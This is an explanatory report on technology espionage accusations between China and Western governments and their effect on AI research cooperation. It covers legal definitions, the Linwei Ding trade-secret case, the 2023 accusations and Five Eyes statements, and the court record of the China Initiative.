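# Technology espionage accusations between China and Western nations and their effect on AI research cooperation

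## What counts as technology espionage, and what is AI research cooperation?

China and Western governments accuse each other of stealing advanced technology and of spying on the people who develop it. The accusations became unusually public in 2023, and by 2026 many of them concerned artificial intelligence (AI). The two sides also work together a good deal in this field. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries.

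The FBI is the United States' federal investigative and domestic counter-intelligence agency. MI5 is Britain's domestic security service. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service. The FBI and MI5 belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

### Five kinds of conduct behind the word "theft"

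State spying is the secret gathering of information by an intelligence service or people working for one. The information need not have commercial value. Section 1 of Britain's *National Security Act 2023*, for example, makes it an offence to obtain or disclose protected information for a purpose that the person knows or ought to know is prejudicial to the UK's safety or interests, if the conduct is linked to a foreign power.

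In October 2026, it came to light that hackers had emailed AI experts under borrowed names, including that of Lynne Parker, a former White House science official. *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) describes the first emails as harmless invitations to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee". Anyone who answered received a link to a fake login page built to capture passwords. The security company Proofpoint attributed the campaign to a Chinese group based on its malware, internet infrastructure and choice of targets, according to *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026). The targets included specialists in AI regulation and export controls, so the hackers were probably after policy thinking more than algorithms. Beijing has long denied carrying out cyber-espionage.

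Economic espionage is narrower, a specific crime in American law. A person commits it by taking a trade secret "intending or knowing" that this will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. The penalty is up to 15 years in prison, according to the text of section 1831 reproduced by WIPO, the United Nations' intellectual property agency. A trade secret, under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), is information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not know it. A company counts as a "foreign instrumentality" only if a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors it, so a private firm does not qualify merely by being Chinese.

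Trade-secret theft for private gain (section 1832) covers the same acts of copying and taking, but the thief must intend to benefit someone other than the owner, and intend or know that the theft will harm the owner. The maximum prison sentence is ten years. The two crimes therefore differ in what the thief intended or knew, which files and download logs cannot establish on their own.

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, shows how much that fact can matter. Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material on Google's AI data centres while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* described this as the first conviction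 on AI-related economic espionage charges. Prosecutors had pointed to his application to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai and to two state-controlled entities that they said he meant to help. The trial judge, Vince Chhabria, found this evidence insufficient. In August he threw out the espionage counts and let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), so Ding's copying has so far been held to be trade-secret theft but not economic espionage.

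British law defines the offence differently. Under section 2 of the National Security Act 2023, obtaining or disclosing trade secrets carries up to 14 years in prison where there is a link to a foreign power. A person can be guilty if they ought reasonably to have known that their conduct was unauthorised. The section also protects information that an owner would be expected to guard, even if the owner did not.

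Breach of contract means breaking a promise, such as a confidentiality clause or a website's terms of use. The usual remedy is a civil suit, and there may be no crime. For example, a customer might pay for access to a chatbot and, against the seller's terms, train a rival model on its answers, a practice called distillation. A court could find that the customer broke the contract without finding a theft. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three American agencies accused China-based AI companies of distilling US models. But American law counts breach of a duty to maintain secrecy among the "improper means" of getting a trade secret, so an engineer who breaks a non-disclosure agreement may also be committing a crime.

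Lawful acquisition covers every other way of obtaining technology, such as hiring people, buying stakes in companies and reading published papers. The American definition of "improper means" expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation. In AI, for example, expertise moved lawfully from an American firm into Chinese industry through Microsoft Research Asia. Microsoft founded the laboratory in 1998 to draw on Chinese talent, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI.

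Security officials do not always keep this last category separate. In a joint appearance with the head of the FBI, published as MI5 (2022), *Joint address by MI5 and FBI Heads*, Director General Ken McCallum listed ways the Chinese Communist Party extracts advantage from Britain. His first example was covert theft by an MSS officer. His second was Smith's Harlow, an engineering firm that sold quality-control procedures and training to a Chinese company for £3 million, shared more of its know-how, and went into administration after the buyer dropped the deal. McCallum said this involved no clandestine methods. By his account it was a ruinous deal and possibly a breach of contract, but he still included it in a speech about a covert threat.

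China's legal definition of espionage is different again. Article 4 of the National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) counts stealing or illegally buying any data "related to national security or interests" as espionage, even when a foreign organisation with no tie to a spy agency does it. The MSS has also warned that scattered public information can expose core secrets once somebody collects and analyses it, according to Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies recruit individuals in China through paid photography, research tasks* (2026). Chinese officials may therefore regard a survey of open sources as intelligence work, even if their US counterparts would consider it ordinary scholarship.

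Some accusations fit more than one category. On 30 September 2026, MI5 issued a public alert about the China General Technology Research Institute, which it believes exists mainly to fund research that improves the MSS's technical ability to spy. *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026) reports that more than 100 academics based in Britain had contributed to projects the institute funded, on subjects including AI. The Chinese embassy called the allegations "purely fabricated". If MI5 is right, a spy service paid for useful work, which is a serious matter for a security agency but is not well described as "theft".

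### The kinds of cooperation at stake

Bucknall and colleagues use "cooperation" to cover both coordination and collaboration. Coordination means stating common aims and pursuing them separately, as when ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement on AI in Seoul. Collaboration means doing the work together, as when the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested a model.

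Co-authored papers are the most visible form of collaboration. Researchers track it by the co-authorship share, the fraction of papers with authors from institutions in both countries. In AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, but most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

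Papers usually begin with people meeting, so conferences and exchanges of students and staff form a second layer of cooperation, which depends on visas. McCallum put the number of Chinese students at British universities at almost 150,000 in 2022, and called their presence good for both sides "in almost all cases". Researchers can also cooperate through open models without meeting. A developer posts a trained model for anyone to download, and a laboratory in the other country can study or extend it without contacting the developer.

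In joint safety research, rivals would work on the same technical problem, such as how to verify that a country is keeping an agreement about AI. Expert dialogues are less demanding. Diplomats call them Track II dialogues when the experts do not officially represent their governments. One example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings where scientists have produced consensus statements. Talks between governments started late and have been more limited. The American and Chinese presidents first discussed AI at a meeting in 2023. Officials held a dedicated dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

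### Why AI is a hard case

Much AI research is public. In 2015, for example, a team at Microsoft Research Asia published residual networks, a design that made it practical to train neural networks with many more layers. A published method does not legally qualify as a trade secret because anyone can read it. Chinese and American companies can therefore use methods from each other's published papers without stealing anything.

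The valuable remainder takes two awkward forms, know-how and model weights. Know-how includes how to make thousands of chips work as a single machine, which experiments failed, and what to try next. Ding's files contained material of this kind, including the design of Google's own chips and the software that coordinates them. But engineers take much of their know-how with them when they change jobs, and no employer can keep an engineer's general skill to itself. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who copies the file containing them can run the model without paying for the training, which may have been very expensive. Some developers guard their weights closely, while others release them for free. An investigator who finds a model file on a laptop in Shenzhen therefore has to establish whose it is and on what terms it got there before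 concluding that it was stolen.

AI is also dual-use, meaning that the same methods serve civilian and military ends. A model that finds software flaws helps both defenders and attackers. Chen Yixin, the head of the MSS, made this point in September 2026, when he named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used them against China.

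Safety research carries risks too. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers, which makes it both better behaved and more capable. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon raise a different problem, because designing them draws on knowledge that governments keep secret. A project's title, or even its purpose, is therefore a poor guide to what a partner could do with the results.

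### Four routes from an accusation to a laboratory

Prosecution has the strictest requirements for an accuser, who must prove a defined crime beyond reasonable doubt and in open court. It is also slow. Prosecutors indicted Ding in March 2024. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that by October 2026 he had a 12-month sentence and was appealing his conviction, while the Justice Department was appealing the loss of the espionage counts. The department had earlier run the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, from November 2018 to February 2022.

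A government can put an organisation on a trade or sanctions list without a criminal trial. Export controls ban sending listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries or recipients, or require a licence to do so. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations to which nobody may send controlled items without a licence, and the Treasury's SDN list names people and organisations with whom Americans may generally not do business. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export", so export rules can apply within a single building. The fundamental research exclusion exempts work that researchers intend to publish openly.

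The Ding case also took this second route. On 19 October 2026, two months after the espionage counts failed, the State Department imposed sanctions on his start-up, Zhisuan, and four other Chinese entities. One of the four was MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that, according to the department, had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. The department sanctioned Zhisuan on the ground that it had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant trade-secret theft, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). That test does not require a benefit to China's government, the point on which the prosecution had failed. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing. Such sanctions affect universities indirectly, because national guidance may ask academics to check partners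 against sanctions lists before they start work.

Funding and visa rules affect people who have not been accused of anything. They are part of research security, the rules and checks meant to stop foreign states from misusing research, its funding or its people. In 2020 the United States stopped issuing new visas in certain fields to researchers from universities of the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. Britain tightened its vetting of foreign students in sensitive subjects, and McCallum said that more than 50 students with links to the Chinese military had left. Such rules apply to whole institutions or fields of study, so the state does not have to show that a particular student took a secret. Grants can also come with conditions about foreign partners, and after an alert like MI5's a university has reason to ask who is behind a sponsor.

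Self-censorship requires no official decision. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity for fear of suspicion or punishment. In its *National Security Act 2023* guidance, the University of Cambridge warns researchers that the act could affect their collaborations and advises them on how to comply. Some will follow the advice and carry on, but others may decide that working with a Chinese partner is not worth the trouble. The false invitations of July 2026 could do similar damage, since an expert who has received one has good reason to distrust the next genuine invitation. Magnier (2026) reports in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* that some witnesses at a June 2026 congressional hearing on Chinese economic espionage cautioned against broad anti-China measures. Self-censorship is the hardest of the four routes to measure, because a joint project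 that nobody proposes does not leave a court file, list entry or refused visa.

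## What did China and Western governments accuse each other of in 2023?

In February 2023 the US military shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. Washington called it a spy balloon, and Beijing said it was a civilian airship blown off course. The two countries' intelligence services still kept talking, and in May William Burns, then director of the CIA, met Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS). Unnamed American officials said Burns had used the trip to stress the value of open intelligence channels, according to *Counter-Espionage and State Security* (Greitens, 2025). The main public accusations about technology came in the second half of the year.

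### July: diplomats' emails and British universities

On 12 July, American officials said that Chinese state-backed hackers had breached the security of Microsoft's cloud service and got into email accounts at several US agencies that deal with China. The intrusion came before Secretary of State Antony Blinken's June visit to Beijing. The officials said the hackers had reached only a few people's accounts and no classified systems, according to Fortune (2023). The alleged hack was ordinary state spying, aimed more at diplomacy than technology.

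The next day the British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee published a long-delayed report on China. The committee's nine members oversee the intelligence agencies and routinely see highly classified material. In its press summary, the committee called British universities "a rich feeding ground" for China and said China wanted both political influence and economic advantage from them (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2023). It said that, to control debate, China put pressure on universities through fees and funding, on academics through inducements and intimidation, and on Chinese students by monitoring them.

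Much of the committee's discussion of economic advantage concerned conduct that was open and probably legal. The committee said China "often acts in plain sight" by directing, funding and joining research that suits its ends, especially work that could help its military. Universities often agreed to hand over data and intellectual property as a condition of the funding, and some seemed happy just to take the money.

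The committee also alleged theft, calling universities an "easy option" for stealing intellectual property because information in a joint project may be less well protected. It warned that Chinese companies, academic bodies and ordinary citizens were liable to be drawn into espionage, "willingly or unwillingly". A university can do little with a warning so broad that it covers every Chinese colleague.

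The committee named no university, project or stolen item in this summary, and it did not mention AI. It was much more specific about the failings of the British government, which had no comprehensive list of the sensitive research that needed protecting. When the committee drafted the report, academics who wanted advice on Chinese interference had no point of contact in government.

In *Intelligence and Security Committee Report* (2023), Prime Minister Sunak welcomed the committee's report and called China an "epoch-defining challenge". But he also pointed out, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *UK response to Chinese intelligence threat completely inadequate says report* (2023), that the inquiry had begun in 2019 and taken most of its evidence in 2020, before two government reviews of security policy. The committee's information about the universities was therefore about three years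 old when the report was published.

### July and August: the Wuhan earthquake centre

On 26 July, Wuhan's emergency management bureau announced that overseas hackers had attacked network equipment at the city's earthquake monitoring centre. Local police said they had found a Trojan horse, a malicious program disguised as a harmless one, that could steal data on how strongly the ground had shaken.

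The state-run Global Times and a social media account run by the state broadcaster CCTV then said that the attack came from the United States and had government backing, according to RNZ's *China says Wuhan earthquake centre attacked by overseas hackers* (2023). Asked for comment, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning referred to the Chinese agencies' account of a hacker group with overseas government links, according to the ministry's *Spokesperson's Remarks on Hacker Group With Overseas Government Background* (2023). The US embassy in Beijing did not immediately answer questions from Reuters.

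The police called the theft of earthquake data a serious threat to national security, but The Record's *China accuses U.S. of hacking earthquake monitoring equipment* noted that the reason was unclear. On the day of the announcement, the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian (2023) raised the same question in *Why Did the US Attack China's Earthquake Monitoring Center?*, asking whether such data was not already public.

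The accusation became more definite on 14 August, when Global Times' *China identifies the culprits behind cyberattack on Wuhan Earthquake Monitoring Center* (2023) reported that a team from the state-run National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the Chinese security company 360 had found backdoor software with "characteristics of US intelligence agencies". The newspaper added that the authorities would soon expose a secret American "global reconnaissance system".

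Analysts commonly attribute attacks by pointing to similarities between pieces of malware, but others can check those similarities only if they have the code or a detailed description. In early 2024 the American security company SentinelOne searched for the Wuhan report and could not find it on the websites of the response centre, 360 or any Chinese government agency. No one had published the promised exposé either. At that point the only public evidence for the Wuhan claim was state media's description of a document that outsiders had not seen.

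### The spy ministry opens a WeChat account

On 31 July, between the two Wuhan announcements, the MSS opened a public account on WeChat, China's main messaging and social media app. Until then, the ministry had rarely appeared even in China's own state media. Its first post, titled "Counter-intelligence and Counter-espionage Require Whole-of-Society Mobilization!", described the newly amended Counter-Espionage Law and called for rewards and protection for people who report threats.

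Greitens traces the ministry's account partly to Chen Yixin, who had promoted social media in his previous job, and partly to a party meeting in May 2023 where Xi Jinping stressed the need to educate the public about security. The account was therefore aimed mainly at Chinese readers. One post told them that "The Bourne Supremacy is all around us." Some posts described foreign spies the ministry said it had caught, and others retold old CIA failures or gave step-by-step instructions for reporting a suspect.

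On 16 August, two days after the second Wuhan announcement, the ministry used the account to warn about data security. It cited a 2020 hack of an airline's passenger records, a 2022 case involving high-speed rail data, and a foreign consulting company that engaged dozens of people in China in 2021 to collect shipping information, according to Global Times' *Ministry warns of data security risks after US agencies identified behind cyberattack* (2023). The last example resembles ordinary trade research.

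The ministry's stories about human spies were somewhat better supported than the Wuhan claim. By early 2024 it had published four such cases, three involving alleged US agents and one involving an alleged British agent. American officials confirmed one of the US cases to journalists off the record, according to SentinelOne.

### September: Northwestern Polytechnical University and Huawei

In 2022, Chinese investigators accused the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does aerospace and defence research. On 14 September 2023, China's virus response centre said it had identified American spyware called SecondDate in the attacks. The state broadcaster CGTN reported the centre as saying that the program had run secretly on thousands of network devices in many countries.

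Of the Chinese accusations, this one concerned academic research most directly. It was also more specific than the Wuhan claim, since the investigators named the tool. But a university that works on weapons and aircraft is a conventional target for a foreign intelligence service. CGTN did not say that American companies had profited from the break-in, and it did not include an American reply.

In a WeChat post on 20 September, the MSS accused the NSA's hacking unit, the Office of Tailored Access Operations, of breaking into servers at the headquarters of the telecoms company Huawei in 2009 and monitoring them continuously. The ministry also accused the unit of tens of thousands of attacks on Chinese networks and called the United States the "Empire of Hacking".

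The ministry gave no details of what had happened at Huawei after 2009, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral. Western newspapers had already reported the core of the claim in 2014, when they used documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden to describe an NSA operation against Huawei. The Huawei accusation therefore had independent support that the Wuhan one lacked.

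The timing probably mattered too, because Huawei had just released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip despite years of American sanctions. On the day of the post, Mao Ning accused Washington of "overstretching" the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies. The day before, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo had said that she was "upset" by the phone's release during her visit to China, and that she had seen no evidence that China could make such chips at scale. Bloomberg reported no American response to the hacking claim.

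Washington and Beijing were partly accusing each other of different offences. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping had agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies, or knowingly support such theft. American officials say that China breaks this agreement by stealing commercial secrets. China's Ministry of State Security described the US National Security Agency as spying on a company, which the agreement forbade only if the purpose was to give other companies an advantage. Beijing attaches little importance to this distinction. The ministry says Washington presents itself as a victim to persuade other countries to remove Chinese equipment from their networks.

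SentinelOne harshly criticized China's claims that it had been hacked. It found that Chinese reports mostly recycled leaked American documents until 2023, and that the accusers offered no technical evidence from the middle of that year. The company works in the American security industry and wrote as an open critic of Beijing, but its complaint is easy to check because anyone can see whether a technical report has been published. It also suggested that Chinese secrecy laws probably stop security companies from publishing their data. The missing reports are therefore a good reason to withhold belief, but they do not prove that the attacks never happened.

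### October: five spy chiefs at Stanford

On 17 October the heads of the Five Eyes' domestic security services appeared together in public for the first time, at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University in Silicon Valley. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said that there was "no greater threat to innovation than the Chinese government", according to the Hoover Institution's transcript (2023).

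In the transcript, only Wray accused China of trying to steal AI, although press coverage gave the impression of a joint warning. He put AI first in a list of targets that also included quantum technology, biotechnology and robotics. Because America leads in AI, he said, "the Chinese are keenly interested in stealing our AI". He also said that China had already stolen more personal and corporate data than any other nation, and he feared that AI would help it exploit that data and hack more effectively. Wray gave no example of a stolen model, dataset or algorithm.

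Ken McCallum of MI5 talked about AI mainly as something adversaries could use. He said it might give them "new access to dangerous knowledge". He also said that MI5 used AI to transcribe, translate and search thousands of hours of secret recordings.

Mike Burgess, the head of the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation, made the broadest accusation of the day. He said that all nations spy, but that China was stealing intellectual property and acquiring expertise on a scale "unprecedented in human history". He said the harm was greatest when China combined stolen designs with skills learned through legitimate academic exchange and joint ventures. His remarks on AI were about his own service's use of it and the need to keep that use lawful and proportionate.

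David Vigneault of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, who did not single out AI as a target either, argued that whatever Chinese partners learned in Western universities went back into a system organised to find military uses for it. Canada had therefore written new security guidelines for its research funders, and he advised people in cutting-edge fields against working with seven Chinese universities tied to the armed forces. Andrew Hampton of the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service named China as one of the countries responsible for cyber-espionage but made no allegation about AI.

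Vigneault also said that Chinese legislation forces "any person of Chinese origin anywhere in the world" to support the country's intelligence service. Taken literally, that would put a Canadian-born engineer under suspicion because of her Chinese grandparents. The claim was hard to reconcile with what the chiefs said elsewhere in the same conversation. Wray insisted that the threat was the Chinese government, not the Chinese people or Chinese Americans, who were often its victims. Vigneault warned against stigmatising anyone and wanted universities to keep attracting talent from China.

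The chiefs offered few concrete cases on stage. One of the most detailed concerned Russia. The Canadian service had shown a business leader that components from Canada had ended up, without that person's knowledge, in drones used against Ukraine. Wray described a case of repression that involved no technology, in which a Chinese American student praised the Tiananmen Square protesters and the security services visited the student's family in China within a day.

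McCallum gave more detail in an interview during the event. He said that over the previous year MI5 had seen more than 20 cases of Chinese companies considering or attempting to gain access to sensitive British technology through investments or other routes that hid China's role. MI5 believed that one Chinese company had acquired stolen research data from a leading university. It also suspected attempts to get round the controls at two other leading institutions and influence their research. These allegations, reported in the BBC's *MI5 head warns of 'epic scale' of Chinese espionage*, relate more closely to research cooperation than anything said on stage. But the report did not name the companies or universities, so outsiders could not test the allegations, just as they could not test the Wuhan claim.

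FBI Director Christopher Wray told journalists that the bureau had more than 2,000 open investigations linked to China. The bureau opens an investigation when it thinks a suspicion is worth pursuing, and some investigations end without a charge.

China has consistently denied such accusations. Beijing responded to earlier British allegations about hacking by saying that Chinese progress came from "the wisdom and hard work of the Chinese people", as quoted in The Record's *Five Eyes intelligence chiefs warn of 'sharp rise' in commercial espionage* (2023).

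### Ten thousand or twenty thousand, people or businesses?

The most repeated figure from the Stanford meeting also came from McCallum's interview with the BBC. He said suspected Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in the UK on professional networking sites such as LinkedIn, hoping to cultivate them as sources of sensitive information.

In 2021 MI5 said it knew of more than 10,000 cases over five years in which "malicious profiles" had approached British nationals, according to Civil Service World's *Civil servants warned of spying link to social media contacts*. The profiles belonged to criminals as well as hostile states. In a 2022 statement published by the UK government, McCallum attributed more than 10,000 disguised approaches to "foreign spies", without singling out China. The 2023 figure is double the earlier one, as the BBC reported, but this does not show that Chinese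 approaches had doubled, because the earlier count was not limited to China.

The word "businesses" in Mining Technology's headline, *Over 20,000 UK businesses at risk of Chinese espionage warns MI5 chief*, seems to be a reporter's mistake. The 20,000 were people, and the article's first sentence says "people and businesses". MI5 was also trying to warn tens of thousands of companies that might be at risk, so the two numbers may have been mixed up. The BBC gave no figure for how many of the 20,000 people had replied or handed anything over.

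### Advice for small companies

The five services also launched common security principles for technology companies, aimed particularly at start-ups and university spin-outs that had never thought of themselves as targets. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the part of MI5 that advises outside organisations, sets them out in *Five Eyes launches the Five Principles of Secure Innovation*.

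The advice to companies has five parts: know how hostile states might try to get their technology; make someone responsible for managing the risk; build security into products from the start and protect intellectual assets; check the risks that come with investors, suppliers and collaborators; and review security when entering new markets or hiring more staff. The advice on partners, which matters most for joint research, is to manage the risk of collaborating rather than to stop.

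The discussion on stage had been mostly about China, but MI5's *Five Eyes launch drive to secure innovation* (2023) refers only to unnamed "states". The principles were voluntary, but such advice can still change behaviour. McCallum said at Stanford that 84% of the universities that had received MI5's earlier Trusted Research guidance had changed how they made decisions. He did not say whether they had turned down partners or only added paperwork.

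### What was new in 2023

China and Western governments were already accusing each other publicly before 2023. In July 2021 the United States, Britain and the European Union jointly condemned China over the mass hacking of Microsoft email servers. SentinelOne dates Beijing's media campaign about American hacking to that statement. It counted two mentions of the US National Security Agency (NSA) in Global Times in 2021, and 24 mentions in connection with hacking tools or operations in 2022. In 2023 China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) started to make accusations under its own name, where hundreds of millions of Chinese people could read them.

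On the Western side, McCallum and Wray had already appeared together in 2022. At Stanford, three more services joined them, and they spoke to local investors and founders. This spread the message further but added little proof, since the five services are allies that share intelligence and their accounts are not independent.

AI was a new but still small part of the accusations. In his prepared statement, McCallum listed it first among the technologies that would give leading states "the power to shape all our futures", and Wray called it a target for theft. China's accusations that year concerned an earthquake centre, a university and a telecoms company. Governments were already acting faster than public evidence was emerging. On the day of the Stanford meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China. Two weeks later, Chinese, American and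 British officials met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss AI safety.

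## How much of it has been proved?

The theft conviction of former Google engineer Linwei Ding still stands, but most other accusations of AI theft have never gone to court.

A guilty verdict is the strongest evidence available, because the defence has seen and challenged the case, and the jurors had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt. An indictment is much weaker. In the United States, a grand jury approves it, usually after hearing only from prosecutors, and needs only probable cause of a crime. A technical report on a hack can be persuasive if it includes data that other analysts can check, although it is easier to identify a tool than the person who used it. An official statement with no supporting data is the weakest evidence.

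### The engineer who copied Google's files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres, so he was entitled to read much of what he later took. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he started uploading confidential material to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He pasted text from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. According to The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business, a member of Google's security team testified that this removed details the company's monitoring software used to spot leaks, such as the author and the original folder.

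Ding copied 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors said about 2,400 of those pages contained 105 trade secrets, which covered Google's AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. They did not accuse him of taking a trained model.

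Ding was looking for a job in China when the copying began. That May he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a young Beijing technology company. A month later the company offered to make him chief technology officer. In August the chairman asked him to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal library, and asked whether any of it was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was no longer confidential after a person left the job. That may be true of general skill, but Ding still worked at Google and was copying the documents.

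He left Rongshu in April 2023 and set up his own company, Zhisuan. In November he pitched it to investors in Beijing, proposing on a slide to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. While he was on one of his trips to China, an intern swiped his badge at the Google office so that he seemed to be at work.

In early December Google's security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files, but he told an investigator that he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. The investigator closed the case. About three weeks later someone outside the company told Google about the Beijing pitch, and staff searched its logs and found the earlier uploads. FBI agents searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

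At the trial two years later, prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone. His lawyers said the notes were a personal record of his work. An expert witness for the defence, who had read the 105 documents, thought it "very implausible" that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. The jury took less than three hours to convict him on all 14 counts.

Judge Vince Chhabria later threw out the seven espionage counts, largely because of the timing of the evidence. Before the trial, he had ruled that a theft can be economic espionage even if no government sponsored it, Courthouse News reported. He also rejected Ding's argument that the secrets had to reach somebody. Prosecutors therefore had to show only that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controlled. But Ding had finished uploading the files by the spring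 of 2023, and the evidence of his plans to work with state bodies dated from that autumn. In November, for example, he discussed an investment with Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai.

Prosecutors argued that jurors could infer that Ding had such a plan as early as May 2022. Judge Chhabria called this a "real stretch" in June 2026. Prosecutors also pointed out that Ding had downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, when his interest in state partners was clear. Chhabria replied that they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft.

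In his August ruling, Chhabria said nothing indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. By late 2023 Ding had formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In April 2025, Chhabria had said he could not "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

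Each of the remaining counts carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Both sides have appealed, so neither result is final.

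### Espionage cases outside AI

American prosecutors have proved economic espionage for China in industries older than AI. In 2021 a jury in Ohio convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of conspiring to steal aircraft-engine secrets, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, cited the case as an example of covert theft in his 2022 speech with the FBI.

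Another case shows that convicting the alleged buyer can be much harder than convicting the seller. Walter Liew, an engineer in California, sold the chemical company DuPont's process for making a white pigment to China's state-owned Pangang Group. A jury convicted him in 2014, and he received 15 years in prison. Prosecutors had charged Pangang in 2012, the first time they had used the Economic Espionage Act against a company owned by the Chinese government. They spent years arguing over how to deliver a summons to a foreign company and whether Pangang had immunity, and they won the immunity rulings. The trial opened on 7 July 2026, when some of the alleged conduct was almost 30 years old. Six days later the Justice Department dropped the case permanently without giving a reason, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026).

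### The China Initiative in court

The Justice Department never clearly defined what counted as a China Initiative case, so totals vary. In December 2021, two months before the programme ended, MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases against about 150 defendants. Prosecutors had used the Economic Espionage Act, which covers both economic espionage and ordinary trade-secret theft, in only 19. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, although some cases were still open.

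The cases against academics had the least to do with spying. Prosecutors indicted nearly two dozen academics and accused the overwhelming majority of errors on government paperwork or false statements to investigators, according to Law360's *'Overheated'*. Law360 counted more dismissals than convictions. It also reported that the Justice Department abruptly dropped a group of cases against scientists in July 2021. Internal documents showed that some FBI staff had doubted whether those cases should be brought, and that officials had questioned whether the scientists had broken the law.

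Rowe wrote in the *William & Mary Law Review* that prosecutors had charged none of the professors she studied with economic espionage, but that courts had convicted almost all of them of some crime. Her tally and Law360's probably cover different groups. Hiding a foreign salary from a funding agency can be an offence, but a conviction for it does not show that the professor passed a secret to China.

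The best-known failure was the case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Federal agents arrested him in January 2021, and prosecutors accused him of concealing ties to China when he applied for a grant from the US Department of Energy. They dropped the charges a year later, after department officials indicated that he had not been required to disclose those ties. The US attorney in Boston said her office could no longer meet its burden of proof.

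Anming Hu, a professor at the University of Tennessee, went to trial over his links to a Chinese university. The judge acquitted him of every charge in September 2021, and LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021) reproduces the order.

Studies of the Economic Espionage Act go back further than the China Initiative. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, found that the government never proved 21% of its Chinese defendants guilty of espionage or any other serious crime. That is a high failure rate for such grave accusations, but most of these defendants were guilty of a serious crime. Chinese defendants convicted of espionage received an average of 25 months in prison, compared with 11 months for defendants with Western names.

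Stanford SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act* reports a similar pattern. Prosecutors charged defendants of Chinese heritage with more counts on average, but their cases more often ended in dismissal or acquittal. Share prices of the companies that had supposedly lost secrets also reacted much less when the defendant was of Chinese descent, possibly because investors thought less was at stake. The Stanford summary suggests that ethnic prejudice may have influenced prosecutors. The cases may also have failed because evidence and witnesses in China are hard for American prosecutors to reach, but that would not explain the longer sentences.

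### A collapsed case in London and a conviction in Dresden

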